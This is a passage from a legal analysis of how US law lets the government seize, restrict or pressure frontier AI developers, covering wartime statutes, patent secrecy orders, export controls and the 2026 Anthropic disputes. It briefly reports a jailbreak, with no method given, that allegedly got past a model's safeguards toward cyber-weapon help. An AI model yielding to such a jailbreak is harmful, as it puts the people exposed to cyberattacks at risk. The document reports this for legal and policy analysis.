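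Judges have interpreted this kind of language broadly in wartime. In December 1944 President Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over stores and warehouses of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and retail company, in seven cities. He used a statute that covered facilities equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of articles useful to the war effort. A trial judge ruled that a retailer does not produce anything, but an appeals court reversed him by two votes to one, reasoning that production could include getting goods to the people who needed them. The Supreme Court later set aside the appeals court's ruling because the government had returned the stores, so the ruling is not a binding precedent. It still suggests that a court might accept a data centre as a place of production during a major war.

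### When war has come or is near

The industrial mobilisation statute comes from the National Defense Act of 1916. Congress moved it to section 2538 of Title 10 in 1993, and it has been section 4882 since January 2022. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, allows any department head, not only the secretary of defense, to act for the president.

The statute's order power covers "necessary products or materials" that a person usually produces or could produce. A software company's program is a product in ordinary speech, so this wording fits model weights better than section 18 does. The power to seize a plant is narrower. It applies only to plants that manufacture arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that could be quickly converted to that work. Few people would call training a model in a data centre manufacturing, although it turns electricity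 and data into something new.

In a war, the government might lawfully order a developer to hand over its weights but have no right to occupy a data centre if the developer refused. It could instead prosecute the executives, who would face up to three years in prison, and that threat might be enough to make the developer comply. A court would still have to accept that model weights are "products or materials" and that the military could not do without them.

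A law of March 1917, which Congress wrote to help the Navy buy ships and equipment, gives the president more freedom once a war has begun. One clause of the text, available on FindLaw, lets him requisition all or part of a factory for the government to use or run. He does not have to place an order first or wait for a refusal, and the owner need not have a government contract. He could take a single hall of a data centre and leave the rest to its commercial customers.

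The 1917 law defines a factory to include any "building used for manufacture, assembling, construction, or any process". A government lawyer would argue that computing is a process. But courts usually interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, which here all concern making physical things. They might make an exception for a data centre that guided drones or warships, because the act also covers equipment for ships and aircraft and everything required to produce that equipment. If they did, the law would be the best authority for taking over a data centre in a declared war.

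A right to operate a factory would let officials use the machines inside it, and probably run a model already installed on them. It is weaker authority for copying the weights and taking them to another building, because that goes beyond operating the factory. The other two order-and-seize statutes provide for "rental" of a seized plant, which suggests that Congress had temporary use in mind, not a permanent copy.

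The 1917 law also lets the president claim all or part of the output of a factory that makes war material. If a data centre counted as such a factory, its output would presumably be the model's answers. The military could then claim the model's working time without taking the weights or running the building. This argument is untested and depends on two strained readings in a row, but the government would be asking a court for less than permission to keep the weights.

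### Is a data centre a communications facility?

Customers usually reach a frontier model through the internet, so a president might look to the law on communications networks. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, also cited as 47 U.S.C. § 606, has separate rules for radio and for wires.

The radio rule, subsection (c), applies in any proclaimed national emergency. It lets the president close or take over radio stations and any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The Institute for Law & AI suggests "device" could arguably cover most of the computers and servers used for AI, at least if the systems on them could help with navigation. It considers this use of the power unlikely and doubts courts would allow it.

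The doubt seems justified. Computer chips do emit radiation in that range, but Congress revised the clause in 1951 to deal with radio facilities that might guide an enemy, and a server's faint emissions would not guide an aircraft. A model that plans routes helps with navigation, but not through signals that its hardware emits.

The institute also calls any use of this power on AI completely unprecedented and says that presidents have never used subsection (c). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the history. In June 1941, the Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Director, Office of Government Reports* (1941) advised that the president could already take over radio stations under the emergency then in force. Three days after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of stations. Truman revoked the order in 1947.

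The 1934 provision did not cover telephone and telegraph lines. Congress added them in January 1942, but only for a war or a threat of war, through the bill described in U.S. Congress' *Powers of President—Wire Communications Systems*. An ordinary emergency declaration therefore does not activate the wire rule, subsection (d). Once the president has proclaimed a threat of war, he can close "any facility or station for wire communication" or let a government department use or control it and its equipment.

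The Communications Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental to" the transmission of signals by cable. The government would argue that a data centre is one of those facilities because it receives requests and sends answers by cable. The developer would reply that the data centre is at the end of the line and does something other than transmission. A bank that took customers' instructions by telephone in 1942 did not become part of the telephone network. The Act has a separate term, "information service", for processing or generating information over a network, and that describes a hosted model much better.

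Subsection (d) would be more useful for shutting off a model than for obtaining one. The routers and cables that connect a data centre to the internet plainly belong to a communications network, and a president who closed them would cut the model off from its customers. The statute provides compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but does not mention payment for closing one. To run the model themselves, the armed forces would need control of the computers, and the government's reading of the subsection is weakest when applied to them. Weights are not "apparatus and equipment" in any ordinary sense, so the subsection does not clearly allow officials to copy them.

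Control under subsection (d) must end within six months of the end of the war or threat, or sooner if Congress passes a resolution to end it, which does not need the president's signature. Such a resolution has the same constitutional problem as the one-house veto in section 18. In 2012 President Obama delegated the subsection (d) power to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who could therefore take charge of a seized network once the president made the necessary proclamation.

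### Foreign owners and foreign customers

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 far more than any of these laws. The Institute for Law & AI counted 71 national emergencies, 65 of which relied solely or mainly on the act. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president may then, among other things, "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property, but only if a foreign country or national has an interest in it. The text is in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*.

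The act requires a foreign interest in the property as well as a foreign threat. The first requirement alone would defeat an order to copy the weights of a wholly American developer, even if a foreign enemy had caused the emergency.

Most developers have foreign customers, and foreign investors own shares in them or in the data centres they use. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, named SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi among its first investors. The act covers property in which foreigners have "any interest", and courts have read that phrase broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), an appeals court let the government freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners stood to benefit from them, although the charity legally owned them.

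A shareholder's interest in a company's property is less direct. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court repeated the ordinary rule that owning a company's shares does not by itself make someone an owner of its assets. A foreign fund that owns 2 per cent of an AI developer has an interest in its shares and dividends, but no right to use or inspect the weights. If such a holding were enough to create a foreign interest in the company's property, the act would cover the property of nearly every large American company. A court would have more reason to find a foreign interest in a data centre that a foreign fund partly owned, or in weights that a developer had pledged to a foreign lender as security.

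A foreign customer, such as a bank in Paris that subscribes to a model, has an interest in its contract for the service. The president could probably restrict or prohibit that contract in a suitable emergency. But the customer has no interest in the weights, so its subscription gives the government no obvious right to copy them.

Even a real foreign interest may not justify handing the property to the government. The government's strongest precedent is *Dames & Moore*, in which the Supreme Court upheld orders that made American banks transfer frozen Iranian assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Those assets belonged to a foreign government, and the transfer was part of a settlement with it. In the February tariff case, the Court described the act's verbs as actions a president might take to sanction foreign actors or control domestic ones "engaged in foreign commerce". Making an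 American company give its main asset to the Army does not fit that description well.

The act also has a clause on confiscation, which Congress added after the attacks of September 2001. When the country is in armed hostilities or has come under foreign attack, the president may take full ownership of the property of foreigners who planned, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. In March 2003 President Bush used the clause to confiscate Iraqi government funds in American banks. The war with Iran may count as armed hostilities, but an American developer's weights are not Iranian property. A developer could also argue that Congress would not have needed this clause if "direct and compel" already let the president take ownership.

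The act does not let the president regulate or prohibit imports and exports of "information or informational materials", regardless of format. Two federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether weights qualify. They are information in a technical sense, but the act's examples are things people read, watch or hear, such as films, photographs and news feeds. The exemption might help a developer that wanted to publish its weights abroad, but it would be little help against officials who copied weights inside the United States, because nothing would cross a border.

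The act's main use on AI so far has been less drastic. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models for cyberattacks. The proposal relied on an emergency President Obama declared over foreign hacking in 2015. It sought information about foreign transactions, which is much closer to the act's purpose than a seizure would be.

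In wartime, a president would have a stronger legal power over foreign property. Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act lets the president transfer ownership of any foreign country's or foreign national's property, not just an enemy's, to an agency he chooses. Until 1977 a declared emergency was enough to activate this power, but Congress then limited new uses to wartime.

The act would not let the government take the weights of a wholly American developer. It could let the government take foreign-owned shares in a developer, and a large enough holding would bring control. In 1942 the government took more than 90 per cent of the shares in General Aniline & Film, an American maker of dyes and photographic film that the German company IG Farben had controlled through Switzerland. Officials chose the directors, and the government kept its holding until 1965. A few minority stakes in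 an AI developer today would bring far less control. A data centre majority-owned by foreign investors would be easier to take.

### How the government ran what it seized

The same legal act has worked differently in practice across the government's earlier takeovers. President Wilson took over the railways at the end of December 1917, when wartime traffic had jammed the eastern ports. He relied on a 1916 law that let a president control transport systems in wartime. A version of that law is still in force. Wilson put William McAdoo, his treasury secretary, in charge of nearly all the country's main lines.

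McAdoo ran the competing railway companies as one system. He sent freight by the quickest route regardless of which company owned the track, pooled freight cars and cut duplicate passenger trains. He also raised wages and freight rates. In May 1918 he removed the railway presidents from day-to-day operations and appointed federal managers, many of them from the same companies. Congress set each company's rent at its average operating income over three earlier years. The companies did not get their lines back until March 1920, about 16 months after the fighting stopped.

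The telephone takeover changed less. Congress authorised it by a joint resolution in July 1918, and on 1 August the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, took control of the telephone and telegraph companies. AT&T's managers and engineers kept running the network under an agreement that protected the company's income. Burleson set the rates, introduced an installation charge and raised long-distance prices. When South Dakota objected to the new rates, the Supreme Court upheld them in *Dakota Central Telephone v. South Dakota* (1919). It also refused to consider whether the takeover had been necessary, because that was for the president to decide.

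Federal control did not guarantee that staff would cooperate. In April 1919 thousands of telephone operators in New England went on strike for higher pay, stopping service across much of the region for several days. Burleson's department conceded. The companies got their lines back that summer.

Montgomery Ward's management resisted government seizure. The company had refused the War Labor Board's order to extend a union contract, and its Chicago workers went on strike in April 1944. Roosevelt sent Commerce Department officials to take over the Chicago operation. The chairman, Sewell Avery, would not leave his office, so soldiers carried him out. The government returned the property within two weeks, then seized a larger group of the company's stores and warehouses in December after further disputes. The Army stayed until October 1945, although Avery and his managers gave it little help.

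A takeover of a data centre would probably follow the telephone example if the owner cooperated. The cloud company's engineers would keep the machines running while officials decided whose requests came first and which customers lost their capacity. A single official could also pool several companies' chips for one military project, much as McAdoo pooled freight cars. This would need more than one seizure order, because developers design their software for particular chips and networks and cannot move a model as easily as a railway could reroute a wagon.

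A president who took over data centres today would have a weaker legal basis than Wilson had in either 1917 or 1918. Wilson had a declared war and statutes that named the industries he wanted, and Congress settled the railways' rent within three months. A president today would have to persuade a court that a data centre was a factory for ships' equipment, a plant or a telephone facility.

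## Can secrecy orders and patent law reach a model?

Two American laws that limit inventors' control over their inventions could affect some of the methods behind a frontier model, but they would not get the government a copy of its weights. Patent applicants must describe their invention to the government in writing, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials forbid them to disclose it. Section 1498 of Title 28 lets the government use a patented invention or a copyrighted work without a licence and pay for it afterwards. Both laws apply in peacetime, unlike most of the seizure laws.

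### From application to secrecy order

The main rules are in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. For an inventor who has had no government support, they work in five steps:

1. Filing. The inventor applies for a patent at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).
2. Screening. If the commissioner for patents thinks that publishing the application or granting the patent "might" harm national security, he shows the application to the defence agencies. These include the military departments, the Department of Energy and others that the president has designated, such as the Department of Homeland Security.
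3. Order. If an agency concludes that disclosure "would" harm national security, the commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret.
4. Withholding. Examiners with security clearances assess the application as usual, according to the USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases*, but the office does not publish it or grant a patent.
5. Renewal. An order lasts for up to a year. The commissioner must renew it each year if the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy.

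If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency concerned can skip the screening and ask for an order directly.

Secrecy orders last longer during a war or a declared emergency. Truman's 1950 emergency declaration kept them in force without yearly renewal until the late 1970s. The United States has dozens of declared emergencies today, but the Patent Office still describes yearly renewal as the rule, probably because a modern declaration activates only the powers the president names.

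Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, anyone who knows of a secrecy order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The commissioner may also treat the patent application as abandoned, in which case the inventor forfeits any claim to compensation.

An inventor cannot avoid the review by filing abroad first. If she made the invention in the United States, she must file there and wait six months before applying for a foreign patent, unless the commissioner grants her a licence to apply sooner. If she applies early without a licence, she normally loses the right to an American patent, and a wilful violation carries the same criminal penalties as breaking a secrecy order. Britain has a similar system.

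An inventor who objects to an order can petition the Patent Office to rescind it, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. If the agency refuses, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the secretary of commerce. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that the office will receive five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 to modify one or permit a disclosure. The patent attorney Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, says that an inventor cannot ask a court to lift an order. The Act does not expressly prohibit such a lawsuit, but the only lawsuits it provides for are over compensation.

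### How many orders there are

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the official counts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The figures below are for fiscal years ending on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
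| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The last column counts "John Doe" orders, which cover inventions made without government support. These would include an order on a method that an AI developer had funded itself. The count varies so much that the zero for 2024 is a poor guide to future years. Hansen gives a figure of 18 for fiscal 2025, with a total of 6,543 secrecy orders in force.

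Any one application is still unlikely to lead to a secrecy order. The Patent Office's director, Squires (2026), told Congress that the office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2 per cent more than the year before. On that basis, roughly one application in 1,300 led to an order in 2024. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a figure of about 50 orders a year, which was about right in 2020 but is now much too low.

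The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024, and the National Security Agency requested two. A developer cannot easily predict whether its work would be placed under an order, because the agencies have not released the criteria they use (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

### Whether an order can cover an unfiled invention

AI developers keep their weights and many of their training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents on them. Suppose the National Security Agency hears that a developer has found a much cheaper way to train models. The developer has not applied for a patent, and the agency wants to stop it from publishing the method.

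A government lawyer could argue that section 181 covers more than the patent application, because it directs the commissioner to order "that the invention be kept secret". The USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, part of the office's manual for examiners, gives this reading some support, because it applies an order to the invention's subject matter in any form.

But the rest of the statute is written for inventions with a patent application. Section 181 covers disclosure "by the publication of an application or by the granting of a patent". The commissioner shows the agencies "the application", and the application's owner has the right to appeal. Disclosure is a crime under the statute only if the commissioner has ordered the invention kept secret and is withholding a patent. The breadth of the word "invention" therefore affects what an applicant may say once an order exists, but it does not let the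 commissioner issue an order to someone who never applied.

Congress wrote broader rules for nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act requires people who make certain nuclear inventions to report them to the government if they do not apply for a patent. It also treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it. The patent statute does not mention a similar duty for AI, so a court would have trouble finding one there.

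The Institute for Law & AI deliberately included unlikely powers in its survey of existing powers over frontier models, but left out the Invention Secrecy Act. The omission is understandable, because even a valid secrecy order does not give an agency a working model. The agency can read the patent application, which has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled engineer to use it. But an application for a training method need not include the weights the method produced, and the Act does not require the developer's staff to help anyone use the method.

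### What an order could reach

Developers patent some of their work. In 2019 Google received a patent on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, although its researchers had published the idea two years earlier. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), a Patent Office appeals panel ruled that a Google DeepMind training method was eligible for a patent. The method lets a model learn a new task while preserving its performance on earlier ones. But in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied established machine learning techniques to a new kind of data.

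If a developer filed for a patent on a new training method, a secrecy order could keep the method from foreign competitors, at least until they found it themselves. The order would be much less useful if the developer had already described the method in a paper. Under the rules, an applicant can seek rescission by showing that earlier publications have made the order futile.

An order on a chip design could be more disruptive. Several developers design their own AI chips but rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. A developer under such an order might need a permit before showing the design to TSMC engineers who had not already seen it. The manual lists 18 countries that have reciprocal security agreements with the United States on patent secrecy, and Taiwan is not one of them.

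Secrecy orders could also cover safety techniques. Suppose a developer applies for a patent on a way to find requests that make a model ignore its trained refusals. A defence agency might reasonably worry that attackers would use it. But an order would also prevent the developer from sharing the technique with other companies that could use it to fix their own models.

### Can anyone patent or copyright weights?

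American patent law covers processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. A model's weights by themselves are data, and in *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a collection of data with no physical form fits none of these categories. A developer could try to patent a storage device that contains the weights, but it would give up their secrecy for a patent that might cover little beyond that one set of numbers, and a competitor that trained its own model would end up with different numbers.

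Whether copyright protects model weights is a closer question. The Copyright Act defines a computer program as instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a result, and weights arguably meet that definition. People choose the training data and design the training process, but nobody chooses the individual numbers. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that hard work does not earn a copyright without some originality. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted.

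These cases make it more likely than not that weights fall outside copyright, though neither was about weights. A developer can still claim copyright in the code its engineers write to train and run the model.

### Government use under section 1498

If the government uses a patented invention without a licence, section 1498 limits the owner to suing the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The owner cannot get an injunction to stop the use. The same rule protects contractors that use the invention for the government with its authorisation or consent. A separate subsection applies a similar rule to copyrighted works. Officials do not have to negotiate first or declare an emergency.

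Congress strengthened the protection for contractors in 1918, when the Navy feared that patent lawsuits would delay its wartime suppliers. The government can also bargain by threatening to override a patent. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to buy generic versions of Bayer's patented antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut the drug's price to the government by almost half.

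The government could use section 1498 to help build its own model. If the Pentagon hired a developer to train a military model and a competitor had patented the best training method, the developer could use that method with the Pentagon's consent. The competitor could demand payment from the government but could not stop the project.

Section 1498 removes a patent or copyright owner's power to prevent a use, but it does not require the owner to deliver anything, so it would not make the competitor hand over its existing model. This did not matter for Cipro, because other manufacturers could make the drug. But a contractor could not reproduce a frontier model's weights from a patent on its training method, because the weights also depend on the data, engineering details outside the patent and an enormous amount of computing.

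Section 1498 would help the government more if an agency already had a copy of the model. Suppose the developer had installed it on a military server and the licence then expired. If the weights were copyrightable, section 1498 would prevent the developer from getting a copyright injunction against the agency and leave the developer with a claim for money. The developer could still argue that the agency had broken the contract or taken a trade secret, since section 1498 covers neither claim. If the weights were not copyrightable, the developer would have no copyright claim, and section 1498 would not affect the dispute over them.

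### A developer files and receives an order

Suppose a developer, working with its own money, finds a method that halves the computing power needed to train a new model, and applies for a patent. The National Security Agency decides that publication would help foreign competitors, and the patent commissioner issues a secrecy order.

The restrictions depend partly on the type of order. A developer that has a security agreement with the Pentagon can receive an order that lets it share a classifiable method with people cleared for classified information. Without such an agreement, the developer would probably receive a general order, which forbids disclosure to anyone who does not already know of the method unless the commissioner consents in writing. According to the USPTO manual, general orders often come with a permit that relaxes this rule. A third type, for sensitive but unclassified military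 or space technology, permits wider use while preventing unlawful exports.

A developer under a secrecy order may keep its model and go on using the method to train new ones. The statute makes it a crime to disclose the invention, although some accounts say that an order also forbids developing or selling it. Selling a physical product may amount to disclosure, because a buyer can take the product apart. But a customer who uses a model over the internet does not normally learn how the developer trained it. Publishing the weights would be riskier if other engineers could work out the method from them, so the developer would be wise to ask for a permit first.

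The order would cause more trouble among the staff. Engineers who already know the method can keep working on it together, but the developer needs a permit to explain it to a new employee or to a colleague on another team. The developer must promptly tell any American citizen in the country who has learned of the method about the order and its penalties. Under the manual, the developer must not tell a foreign employee who has learned of the method about the order, and must report her name and address to the Patent Office. She could then describe the method at a conference without committing the crime, which requires knowledge of the order.

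Customers might notice nothing, since the developer can keep selling access on the same terms. But it would have to leave the method out of its technical reports, and it could not give a complete answer to a bank that asked how the model was trained. It would also need permission to explain the method to a cloud company or potential investor that did not already know it.

Withdrawing the application might not free the developer from the order. The order covers the subject matter of the invention, and the Act gives the commissioner, acting on notice from the agencies, the power to rescind it. The criminal provision seems to require that there be a patent to withhold, so the developer could argue that it no longer applies after withdrawal, but an executive who relied on that argument to publish would be taking a serious risk.

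Once the Patent Office says that it would grant the patent if there were no secrecy order, the developer can apply for compensation to the agency that requested the order. The claim can cover damage caused by secrecy and any use the government has made of the invention as a result of the application. If the two sides cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers just. For example, an agency that values the claim at $40 million can pay up to $30 million, and the developer can sue for the rest of what it believes it is owed. Because of this right to sue, inventors do not automatically lose a quarter of the value, as critics say they do. An appeals court held in *Halpern v. United States* (1958) that such a case can be tried behind closed doors while the invention remains secret.

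Proving the loss would be harder. Hansen warns that compensation cannot be speculative, and that an inventor whose product never reached the market may have little evidence of its value. This developer would have records of what the method saved, but it kept those savings by continuing to use the method. To show a loss, it would have to prove what other companies would have paid for a licence, although the order had prevented it from offering one.

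## Can export controls and blacklisting force a developer to cooperate?

Export controls and procurement bans, like secrecy orders, do not give an agency a working model. But they can cost a developer far more than a secrecy order, and officials can offer to lift them in return for testing access, a delayed release or looser contract terms. Officials need no statutory authority for such demands if the developer would rather give in than fight.

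Chip makers have already made a deal of this kind. In 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China, and issued licences after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales. The export statute bars the department from charging a fee to consider a licence application, so it would have struggled to demand the money outright.

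### What export law covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. The president can use it without a war or declared emergency, and unlike Title I of the Defense Production Act, it has no expiry date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations.

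The regulations cover "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the deemed-export rule, a developer that shows a controlled training method to a French engineer in San Francisco has exported it to France. The rule exempts permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum, so it mainly affects staff on work visas.

The bureau normally controls an item by adding it to a published list, but it can act much faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for particular exports because of the risk of a dangerous use. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Officials can give the notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. In August 2022 the bureau used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. In May 2025 it sent them to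 three makers of chip-design software, then withdrew them in July as part of a trade truce with China.

A developer has strong reasons to obey an export order. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, far more than under the Defense Production Act. Congress also exempted export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to ask a court to set aside an unreasonable order. A developer can still argue that an order exceeds the export statute or violates the Constitution, but it will be harder to argue that the officials' reasons were bad.

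### Weights, answers and remote use

Export officials could try to control a model's weights, its answers or a foreigner's use of it. The weights fit the rules best. Sending them to a server in Paris is an export, just as emailing a blueprint there would be. The rule that the Trump administration rescinded in 2025 covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting rule. It left out open-weight models because export regulations do not apply to published technology.

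Some of a model's answers may also count as technology under export controls. If a foreign user asked for a program to break into computers, the reply might contain information necessary to develop a controlled cyberattack tool. Rozenshtein finds this argument plausible, but it supports banning only dangerous answers, not harmless ones such as a cooking recipe. To justify blocking all foreign use, officials would have to show that the developer's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

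Export controls are a poor fit for remote use alone, because the weights stay on American servers. The Commerce Department has long advised that a company does not export anything merely by letting foreigners use its computers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. If it became law and the department put a model's weights back on the control list, a bank in Paris might need a licence to query the model.

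A developer could cite that vote as a sign that the House thought current law did not cover remote use. The government would answer that legislators often pass bills to remove doubt. It could also rely on a separate part of the 2018 act, which lets it control Americans' support for foreign military or intelligence services, or for the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whether or not they export an item. That power would cover a Chinese spy agency's use of a model, but not the bank's.

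### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. By Anthropic's account, the department told it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

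The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thought the department was most likely relying on the export regulations and an "is informed" letter, and he found that theory plausible. But the theory is weakest for an order that covers all foreign access, as Anthropic said this one did.

Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Selling a model to an American in Ohio is not an export, and the 2018 act gives officials no power to prohibit it. A developer that checked its customers' immigration status could have kept the models running for verified Americans. Such checks would be expensive and unpopular, but they would weaken the government's leverage over a domestic release.

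The two sides agreed that a tester had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, but disagreed about how serious it was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration resorted to export controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

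Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

Neither account establishes whether the order was justified. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, officials had good reason to act within hours, because an attacker could have used it over the weekend. But if Anthropic was right, controlling only its models would have achieved little, because attackers could have switched to a competitor's. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, which weakens its explanation unless the other developers had fixed the problem when officials asked.

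Hegseth hurt the government's case by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which made a technical decision look like part of an older quarrel. Both sides signalled that they wanted a quick settlement, and by October the government had lifted the controls. This left open whether a foreigner's use of a model over the internet is an export.

### OpenAI delays a release

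Two weeks after the order, on 26 June, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned to release them to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress describes the exchange in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

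OpenAI waited although no order compelled it to. The think tank argues that an order was unnecessary because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In its view, this is a de facto licensing system, in which the president decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it.

The timing supports that reading but doesn't prove it. OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful with a model that was good at finding security flaws, and it wanted the government's goodwill for other business. A short delay is also a small concession. But if a government can expect a developer to wait for its approval, it has much of the power a licensing law would give it, without having to define which models are dangerous or defend a refusal in court.

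### Two statutes on supply-chain risk

Hegseth had already announced on 27 February that the Pentagon was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also forbade every company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two statutes, and differences in their terms later decided the litigation.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 (FASCSA) |
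|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, extraction of data, or other manipulation of an information technology product |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
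| Notice to the company | None | 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

FASCSA is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth found that the need was urgent, which let him act before giving Anthropic the usual notice.

Congress wrote both laws with foreign threats in mind. In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) found only one publicly reported use of either law: a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. They argued that a contract limit the Pentagon knew about when it signed is nothing like a hidden flaw in a product. The Pentagon could have declined to renew the contract and bought from someone else.

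They also thought that the ban on commercial activity went far beyond what either law allowed. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, also sell to the Pentagon. If they had followed Hegseth's words literally, Anthropic could not have run its models for anyone. The ban could have put more pressure on the company to give in than any of the government's other measures.

The government also had a serious argument. An army that plans around a model needs to know it will work during an operation, whatever its developer thinks of the mission. Endrias and Rozenshtein accept that a supplier with the right to restrict uses could become a single point of failure, but they argue that the statutes do not cover that problem.

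### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two places because the statutes send challenges to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August, she ruled for the company on most of its claims in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic also cannot see the military's prompts. To change the model, it would have to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its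 cloud suppliers would test before use.

The government then fell back on trust. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, but said it could not rely on a company that had become hostile in the press. Lin treated this as close to an admission that officials had punished Anthropic for speaking. Her other evidence was how the government had behaved:

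- Days before the ban, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, on the theory that the military needed Claude.
- On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".
- In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

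The judge concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying Anthropic a hearing. She also held that section 3252 does not cover an American supplier that openly insists on its contract terms, and that nothing in the law authorised the wider ban on commerce with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had skipped some required steps. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his own constitutional powers.

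Lin's order bars the Pentagon from using a power meant for use against saboteurs to punish a supplier it has rejected. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may still choose any supplier it likes, so it does not have to buy Claude.

### The ruling in Washington

The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, which hears challenges under FASCSA, was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage the armed forces' supply of AI during a war.

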